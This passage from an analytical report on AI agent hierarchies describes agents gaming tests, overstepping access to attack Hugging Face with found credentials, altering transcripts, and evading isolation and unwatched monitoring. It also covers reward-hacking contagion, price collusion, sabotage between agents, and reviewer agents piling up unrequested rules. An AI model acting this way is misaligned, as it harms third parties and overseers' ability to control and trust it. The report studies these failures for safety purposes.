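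To judge "polish", the agents required each new version of a world to beat the old one in a blind comparison of 12 screenshots by a panel of AI reviewers. Teams soon learned to fix only what the screenshots showed. The lead noticed, banned this and tightened the rules. By the next morning there was a rulebook of 84 sections, which Mollick had never asked for. Each new problem led to another rule, and nobody deleted any. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and a world took about a day to get through the approvals. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten.

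Mollick then had Fable 5.2 set up a second team to act as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 a day, with most of the quality checks still in place.

This failure was harmless, and Mollick could still redirect the whole operation with a sentence. He also accepts that his own vague instruction started it. But it is a good small example of passive loss of control. The lead was supervising the teams in a sense, since it caught them gaming the test. However, none of the AI reviewers asked whether the growing number of checks still served the purpose of making better worlds. Only Mollick asked that, and he ended up adopting a remedy he hadn't properly read because the numbers improved. Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes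 them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to test for.

The safeguards in the Fermat run would also work for a task like this, since a sandbox limits what agents can reach whether they are proving theorems or drawing storks. But a person would have to look at some of the work to be assured that it is right.

### The cost of splitting the work

The first Fermat proof was correct but repetitive. Claude later assessed it and found that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. About a fifth of the lines were copies, and more than 300 files redeclared the same basic lemma. Claude attributed this to agents proving each piece in isolation. The duplication made the proof hard to maintain. After one update to Lean and its mathematical library, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair.

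A proof can at least be divided easily into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 set-ups with matched budgets and found that extra agents helped only on tasks that could be broken into parts. On tasks where each step depended on the last and required many tools, extra agents could make performance much worse. The paper's formula for predicting performance explained only about half of the variation, and the models it tested are now old, but the distinction makes sense because agents can't work on steps at the same time if each step needs the result of the one before.

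Anthropic now advises many customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026), published less than three weeks before the 1,000-agent experiment, reports that a single agent that loads extra instructions when it needs them frequently beat a team of subagents on quality, often with lower cost and less delay. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service and struggled to make them sound like the same business. Others gave every department its own subagent, so the software copied the organisation chart. Anthropic charges by the token, which makes its advice a little more credible. It still recommends subagents in some cases, such as for parallel jobs or when a single agent's performance drops because it has too much in its working memory.

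A controller's working memory is also the subject of Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents changing one program. Running three of them side by side took about 12 minutes instead of 25. But two of the four had to learn the same part of the program separately, and one ran a command that affected the whole project while the others were still writing. Nothing broke. (In Anthropic's experiment, separate sandboxes and branches guarded against this sort of accident.)

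Garg was surprised by the overhead of checking on the subagents. When he asked for their status, the controller twice pulled in a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, which stayed in its memory and competed for its attention in every later decision. The controller judged this to be the largest overhead of the session, though Garg had no measurements to confirm it. This is a problem for close supervision, because a controller may get worse at directing its subagents as it reads more about them. Short reports avoid the clutter but leave out details that someone may need.

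Garg later found that his subagents didn't automatically receive the coding and design guidance he had loaded for the controller. He considered requiring his own approval before every launch but decided against it because he expected to end up approving the requests without thinking. The controller now tells each subagent which guidance to load, and it asks Garg first only if the batch is unusually large or it is unclear which agent owns a file.

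## The unplanned hierarchy among OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI took on work from an agent that nobody had put in charge. In Anthropic's experiment, published four months later, researchers chose the lead agent and told its helpers to expect work from it. OpenAI meant each of its agents to work alone on its own test question, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

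*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. They drew on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent reasoned and did. The agents got round their isolation and altered some of those transcripts.

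### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called the flag. On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. An agent with several days to work on one of these unsolved tasks had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

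Late on July 8, one such agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board, and they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

They could have submitted those flags and got full marks. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended weakness. Most of what the agents did over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. Many agents shared the mistake. About 95% of those involved ran the same internal research model, they all read the same board, and nobody on it knew that the check didn't exist.

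### How one agent came to give the orders

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent with the same task found it. This agent's published name is PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI had the rest of the name removed. It had a much larger budget than the board's founder, so it could work for much longer. The founder reasoned that the second agent could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

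PHASEONE[big] reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and observed that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It phrased its first orders as polite suggestions and requests. It took one part of a job itself, suggested that another agent take the second part, and asked a third agent to "please take" something else. By about 1 p.m. on July 9, its first day, it had handed out 31 assignments.

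It eventually sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about ways to make a cheated answer look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20% at first to about 5% by July 11. These estimates are uncertain because they compare counts made in two different ways.

The ten per cent figure understates PHASEONE[big]'s reach, because the agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that began with PHASEONE[big]. If those 30 were typical, its orders reached about 360 of the 1,200 agents, although such a small sample is compatible with anything from about 200 to 570. A delegation chain is supposed to start with a person, but these chains started with an agent, because OpenAI had given each agent only a test question.

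In Aghion and Tirole's terms, PHASEONE[big] had no formal authority, since nobody had given it the right to make decisions for the others. It had some real authority because it had the founder's notes, a lot of time, and a better idea than most of who was doing what. It may also have helped that nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Agents often understood terse messages that seemed to leave out essential context, and the investigators suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already shared that context. If so, orders may lose less of their meaning when passed between copies than between different models, which would help a planned team work better but also let a bad order spread further.

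### Recruiters

Some of the experiments could make the agent performing them fail its own task. For instance, an agent might shut down its target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take the risk.

An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, reasoning, "We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A had already seen its flag, so the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and that the result could save hundreds of other agents. The message ended, "please honor commit." KAM1196A hesitated over giving up the rest of its budget, then decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the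 experiment.

The recruiter was wrong that the recruits had nothing to lose. They had already seen their flags, and because no scorer was going to read the transcript, they could have submitted those flags and passed.

Another agent agreed to run a test that might crash it beyond recovery. It announced the test on the board and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

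Agents could also decline to take part. Agent 49903 had thought of a way for an agent to send the others information about the scorer after its own run ended, and several agents tried it at some risk to their own results. When 49903's turn came, it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others and called off its experiment minutes before submitting.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

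Hundreds of agents sharing the same files got in one another's way, so they developed rules. An agent could own a file or a job, and the others were then supposed to leave it alone. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to quit what they were doing, and VETO to block a proposal. These rules were only conventions, and agents could ignore them.

Sometimes the conventions worked rather well. In one team, a shared file vanished while its owner, agent B, was not responding. Agent D had a spare copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, then announced a countdown and waited for a veto. When none came, D restored the file, and B later thanked it.

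On another occasion an agent proposed a higher-stakes action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None of them did, so it went ahead. This resembles having a human on the loop, except that only other agents could object.

The rules did the most harm when agents treated them as a source of permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted GO, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent thought "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. Neither agent had authority over Hugging Face's computers, so the second could not authorise the first to run code on them. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that treated even the absence of a HOLD as permission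 to try some cloud credentials it had found.

The same rules occasionally held agents back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The investigators think the second agent probably took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

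Anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed which agent had sent an order, but not whether that agent had the authority to give it.

### Command changes hands

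The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. The board's founder had asked whether anyone had login details for the site, and on July 10 an agent found some that their owners had accidentally made public. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other work to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part, though some may have done so only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

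PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments during the attack, but other agents led it, including LILY and JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on the company's servers. They divided the work into "lanes" and assigned agents to them. When JAN183411 asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy some data, one agent reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold."

Within two days, command had moved to agents leading a new project. In a planned hierarchy, people at least know which agent is in control. Here, a supervisor who had correctly identified PHASEONE[big] as the main coordinator on July 9 and kept watching it would have been watching the wrong agent by the afternoon of July 11.

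### Why they joined, and whom they didn't ask

Obedience explains only part of this. Most agents already had a motive of their own, and the coordinators gave them a way to act on it. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or get access to it. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group.

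OpenAI had also trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, according to its technical report. Its frontier models learn to hand tasks to subagents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of practice with the official tool. Training for planned delegation therefore probably helped to produce the unplanned hierarchy.

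Some agents also followed the example of others. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned that the task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." Laboratory experiments have since shown misconduct spreading between agents in a similar way. Other agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw what was happening on the board and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't."

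A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, at most about one in 200, and none that did it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another recognized a massive security breach, wondered whether it could notify anyone, and noted that it had no user. Some agents raised the alarm on the message board instead.

The second agent had a point, because nobody was there to respond during these test runs. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. To ask for clarification, though, agents will also need somewhere to send their questions.

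### What OpenAI's staff saw

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this before. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had made a new board.

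OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun in earnest, and then started shutting the tests down. During those eight days, its staff could not predict or steer what the agents were doing because they didn't know about it. The loss of control was serious but reversible, since staff could still stop the agents once they found out.

The incident was also easier to prevent than its complexity suggests. OpenAI has software that reads agents' reasoning and flags misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on its internal service went through the main board. In the Fermat experiment, Anthropic's engineers had deliberately set up a gateway where they could inspect all of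 their agents' traffic. OpenAI's agents had accidentally made the main board almost as convenient for inspecting their messages, but nobody was monitoring it.

### After the coordinators stopped

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, and on July 13 the company locked out the remaining agents.

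It is unclear whether stopping the controllers ended the attack, because many of their subordinates stopped at the same time. The attack had also produced little that helped anyone fool the scorer, so interest in it might have faded anyway.

Later events, however, suggest that to shut down an organisation like this, people have to remove what it has written down as well as stop the agents in charge. On July 13 a new coordinator, CDA23, was organising some of the remaining agents, and they turned back to OpenAI's systems. On July 19, agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. The founder's notes had likewise let PHASEONE[big] pick up where another agent left off. Wiping the board alone hadn't worked in early July, since new agents soon built another.

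### How good is the evidence?

The investigators believe their data capture a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed "large nested trees of sub-agents". These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

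The researchers checked what they could, but admit that they had to defer to the AI's analysis to a substantial extent, much like Tirole's factory owner relying on an inspector whose report he couldn't fully verify. They warn that the AI may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The account of PHASEONE[big] is more vulnerable to this error than most of their findings, and much more so than the total message count, because it depends on an AI's judgement of which messages counted as assignments and which agents were following which.

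OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that they flagged any important cuts.

Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some experiments would have been impossible for a lone agent, because the agent that ran them couldn't stay around to use the result. Yet by July 13 the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. PHASEONE[big] put an agent in charge of finding out what made the agents' virtual computers reset, and that agent made almost no progress. Others kept announcing patterns in the resets that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that was blocking a shared queue and ignoring requests to pause.

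### A warning, or a lapse in security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, researchers had documented cheating in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, thinks the July incident went more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months of the report, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could tamper with the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, and it would gain power as the company handed more of its work to AI. She accepts that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people.

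In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argues that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel misplaced the blame when he described the agents as civilizations whose members sacrificed themselves. OpenAI described the behaviour more plainly as cheating, persistence and unauthorised communication, which in Olson's view requires no loyalty or fear of death. She blames OpenAI for using inadequate safeguards and for failing to act on warning signs it had seen months earlier. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she writes. In a reply quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel defends his language partly on the grounds that the agents had "spontaneously organized hierarchies".

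Olson is right about the safeguards and that the word "sacrifice" in a transcript is no evidence of feeling. But the hierarchy doesn't depend on what the agents felt, because some agents gave assignments and others carried them out. Blaming people also offers limited comfort, since people will make such mistakes again. Anthropic's misconfigured tests, which accidentally connected Claude to the internet, are another example.

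Another sceptical argument is that the agents misbehaved in pursuit of harmless aims. The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on the view that the models were misaligned in their means and not in their ends, because they used forbidden routes to pursue the goal they had been given. In a sample of 100 agents, 97 were after the scorer, which fits this view. It is harder to explain why some agents put their own task at risk to benefit others, or why, as OpenAI found, some stopped reasoning about their own task and sought whatever access might be useful to the group. ndurner also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argues that cheating on a test doesn't imply the more dangerous tendencies to gather resources and resist being shut down. The evidence for those tendencies is mixed, since 66 agents in the same sample were interested in getting shared infrastructure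 or credentials, which are resources, but some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, which doesn't suggest self-preservation.

The disagreement with Cotra is mostly about future models. In July the agents aimed their deception at an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. OpenAI's early tests also suggest that its normal product settings can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this way. Both findings support the sceptics' view of this incident. Cotra's case is stronger for future models, because the agents built a working chain of command in under a day without a common plan or hostile aim. If one of them had been trying to escape human oversight, it could have posted assignments on the same board, and the agents reading them would have had no reliable way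 to distinguish them from the other assignments.

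## Experiments on how errors and misconduct spread between agents

The agents in OpenAI's July incident mostly ran the same model, read the same message board and faced tests they couldn't pass, so it is hard to say how much of their misconduct came from orders and how much from copying. Controlled experiments can vary these factors one at a time. Most study groups of equals, and their results apply to a hierarchy mainly when subordinates can see one another's work. A few compare hierarchies with other structures, or test whether a subordinate refuses a harmful order.

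### Anthropic's groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments on groups of Claude agents. In the most successful one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and another agent made the final decision on each. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the agents working separately had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

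Groups did much worse when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and every game was bad. Agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, then abandoned most of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

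The researchers also varied the chain of command in this experiment. One version of the prompt made a single agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, another prescribed roles, and a third only told the agents to form teams. The choice made little difference to how well the agents built a game, which is what Anthropic was measuring, so the result is weak evidence about whether having a CEO makes misconduct more likely.

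Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. In one run, they sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

This sameness can also produce collusion. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A controller therefore can't assume its subordinates will act independently just because it keeps them from communicating directly.

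The worst behaviour came from incompatible orders. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although its agents often locked the others out first.

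A single controller assigning all three jobs might have noticed that they conflicted, which is a point in favour of hierarchy. But two controllers sharing a system could start the same fight with many more agents on each side. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the fight with a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up the job their user had assigned. This was sensible, but a little worrying because no person had agreed to it.

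Two other experiments put agents in a position similar to a controller's, where the right decision depends on what others report. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but it could have identified the liar by comparing overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

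In the other experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models only 17% to 36%, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A controller could do as well as that single agent only if its subordinates reported the facts that mattered.

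### How one cheat becomes many

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. For example, an agent might write a program that recognises a test question and prints the expected answer without calculating anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this behaviour spreads, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and the main predictions in advance.

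Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a test for an adding program might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code would always fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could break the instructions by adding a special case that returns 5 for that sum.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In these live teams, cheats may have appeared first on the problems that were easiest to cheat on, but the result was about the same when Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the record.

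The table compares results from several of the experiments, all with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 81 of 84 (96%) |
| A teammate's cheat with no label | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The same, plus an honest agent's warning | 18 of 84 (21%) |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 59 of 172 (34%) |

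The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw its verdicts cheated, several times the rate among agents that saw an empty record. When the rejection came from an automatic label instead of the reviewer, most agents copied the cheat.

Rejected cheats probably still spread because they are working examples. Honest code always fails the faulty test, so the record shows an agent one piece of code that passes and several that don't. Labeling a cheat as accepted also gives agents permission, and they often cited the acceptance when explaining why they had copied it. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, with no example to copy. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. This seems worth trying, since cheats left in the record can show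 other agents how to pass.

Warnings worked best when they came early. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate's warning if the system had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had accepted it. An auditor's note reversing the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no code was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

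The effect of seeing a single accepted cheat varied widely by model. It raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are safer, because another 2026 study that Vaid cites found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Also, all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran the same model.

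These agents were equals, and the AI reviewer could accept or reject work but didn't assign any. The study still suggests that a controller's choice of what to show its subordinates matters a lot. If it passes accepted work around as an example, one cheat can spread to a hundred agents. If it shows each subordinate only its own task, they have nothing to copy, but they may duplicate one another's work, as agents did in Anthropic's first Fermat proof.

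Replacing subordinates with new agents may also help. Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### Chains, flat groups and hierarchies

In an early comparison of structures, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent produce errors in each of six existing multi-agent systems. The systems worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell least in hierarchies, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The researchers attribute this to the top agent seeing several versions of an answer, which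 lets it discard a bad one.

Huang and colleagues tested old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and only two systems for each structure. More importantly, the faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a subordinate. The study found that a sound controller can absorb a subordinate's errors, but it did not show that hierarchies are safe.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, covers more than 29,000 runs in which messages between agents were lost, delayed or damaged. Flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults, while chains completed 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%. Nearly all of the difference arose where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks the work or makes the decision. In flat groups, the evidence could also reach that agent by another path.

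The two results can be reconciled because the top agent in Huang's hierarchies had several answers to compare, while the deciding agent in Zhou's received its evidence by only one route. An engineer could add a second route and still keep the hierarchy. Without one, the controller may not notice a problem with its evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that 76.2% of failures caused by partly missing content gave no immediate sign of error.

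The latest version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* extends its comparison to 260 set-ups. It uses the agents' transcripts to estimate "error amplification", the extra work that coordination failures caused, at 17.2 for agents working separately, 7.8 for peers that debated and 4.4 under a controller. Failure rates on whole tasks varied much less. They were 53.7% under a controller, 52.3% for debating peers and 53.4% for a single agent. Only the separate agents, whose answers nobody compared, did clearly worse, at 63.0%. Having somebody check the work seems to matter much more than whether a controller or a peer does it.

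Those tasks were harmless, but in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents running GPT-4o. The fairest comparison is between two systems built with the same toolkit, LangGraph, one with a controller and one without. The table shows how often each system fully carried out the harmful task.

| Harmful task | With a controller | Without |
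|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code | 52.8% | 24.5% |
| Following harmful instructions added to a harmless request | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| Misusing websites | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Carrying out openly harmful requests | 19.0% | 27.6% |

The controller made results much worse for code tasks, somewhat better for two other kinds of task, and hardly changed them for the fourth. The choice of toolkit mattered about as much. Magentic-One, which also has a controller, carried out 83.7% of the harmful code tasks, 31 percentage points more than LangGraph's controller version. So finding out whether a particular hierarchy is safe requires testing that hierarchy.

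### Weak and misleading subordinates

Companies often save money by running subordinates on a cheaper model than the controller's, which can expose the controller to attack. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with forged information supporting a wrong answer. The researchers counted cases where the controller gave the right answer when working alone but the attacker's answer after delegating. In the largest comparison, this happened in 11 of 540 runs when the subordinates were as capable as the controller, and in 553 of 900 when they were weaker. Delegation did no harm when none of the information was forged, so the researchers blame the weak subordinates rather than delegation itself.

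Capable subordinates also help with ordinary work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams with strong subordinates and a weak controller did better on a web-research test than teams with a strong controller and weak subordinates. This suggests that someone who can afford only one strong model might do better to use it for the subordinates than for the controller.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines what happens when a subordinate gives a controller unsafe advice. The controller carried out the dangerous action in 42.6% of tasks where it had accepted the advice, compared with 12.2% where it hadn't. An independent check reduced acceptance from 63.8% to 34.9%. Consulting all four subordinates was less reliable, because the controller more often found evidence for the risky action as well as against it. Checking has to happen before the controller acts, because 96.1%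 of the completed actions left their harmful change in place.

### A fault at the top

None of these experiments isolates the effect of putting an AI in command. Huang and colleagues did not tamper with the top agent. Zhou and colleagues left the controller's first message alone because damaging it could have prevented the work from starting. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a controller's failures affect every agent below it, since those agents generally can't see the whole task. This argument is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result.

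*From Spark to Fire* (2026) comes closer to testing how a controller's error spreads. The researchers planted a small error in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many other agents adopted it. When the agents were arranged in a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. But the first agent in a chain only passes work on, whereas a controller manages the other agents and collects reports that it could use to discover its mistake.

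*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) is the most direct test of leadership. Fukui ran groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden leader or no leader. In one part of the study, the groups reviewed a software design containing a contradiction, a security hole and an intrusive scheme for monitoring employees. Every group found at least one of these problems, so by that measure the task was too easy to reveal any effect of leadership. Groups with a hidden leader did score higher on "dissociation", but that score combines counts of certain keywords with the share of private monologue, and it is unclear how it relates to people's ability to control the agents.

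A better experiment would keep the agents, tools and task the same and put an identical fault first in a subordinate and then in the controller. It would measure how much harm the fault did in each position before a person could stop it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though it would not be especially hard to do.

### Whether subordinates refuse

Subordinates that refuse harmful orders would limit a controller with bad aims, and could catch bad requests that an honest controller missed. But human employees follow many orders without weighing them (management theorists call this range of orders the "zone of indifference"), and AI subordinates may do the same.

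Arora and colleagues recorded which agent stopped each harmful task. When the requests were openly harmful, the controllers in two of the three toolkits refused at the planning stage in 79% and 87% of runs. Magentic-One's planner stopped only 3% of runs, but its subordinates stopped another 52%. Subordinates can therefore stop harmful tasks that the controller lets through. Controllers sometimes overrode a subordinate's refusal, for instance by giving the job to a different subordinate, but this happened in fewer than 5% of runs on every test.

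Arora and colleagues also warn that a controller can hide a harmful aim by splitting it into tiny orders. Magentic-One gave its web-browsing agent orders like "click button", and in 66% of the website tasks no agent objected. The figure was 30% for LangGraph, which gives its subordinates larger pieces of work, but LangGraph's controller had already refused about half of the tasks during planning. In both systems, the subordinates stopped about a third of the tasks that reached them, so these numbers are weak evidence that the size of the orders made the difference. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives better reason to worry, because it describes a case outside the laboratory in which a hacking group divided a campaign among subagents to get past their safeguards.

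*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of obedience. One agent, the planner, was asked to plan a harmful task, and another, the executor, was supposed to carry it out. The executor was told that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor, the executor complied 6.3% of the time when the planner had refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner had written out steps. That gap probably exaggerates the planner's influence, because the planner likely refused the most blatant requests, which the executor might have refused anyway.

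Changing the executor's instructions gives cleaner evidence. When the researchers told it to "evaluate independently", compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% for a DeepSeek model. When they only left out the claim of approval, compliance rose for GPT-4o-mini and fell for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 4.5, as an executor, complied with 17.8% of openly harmful requests that came directly and 1.1% of those that came through a planner.

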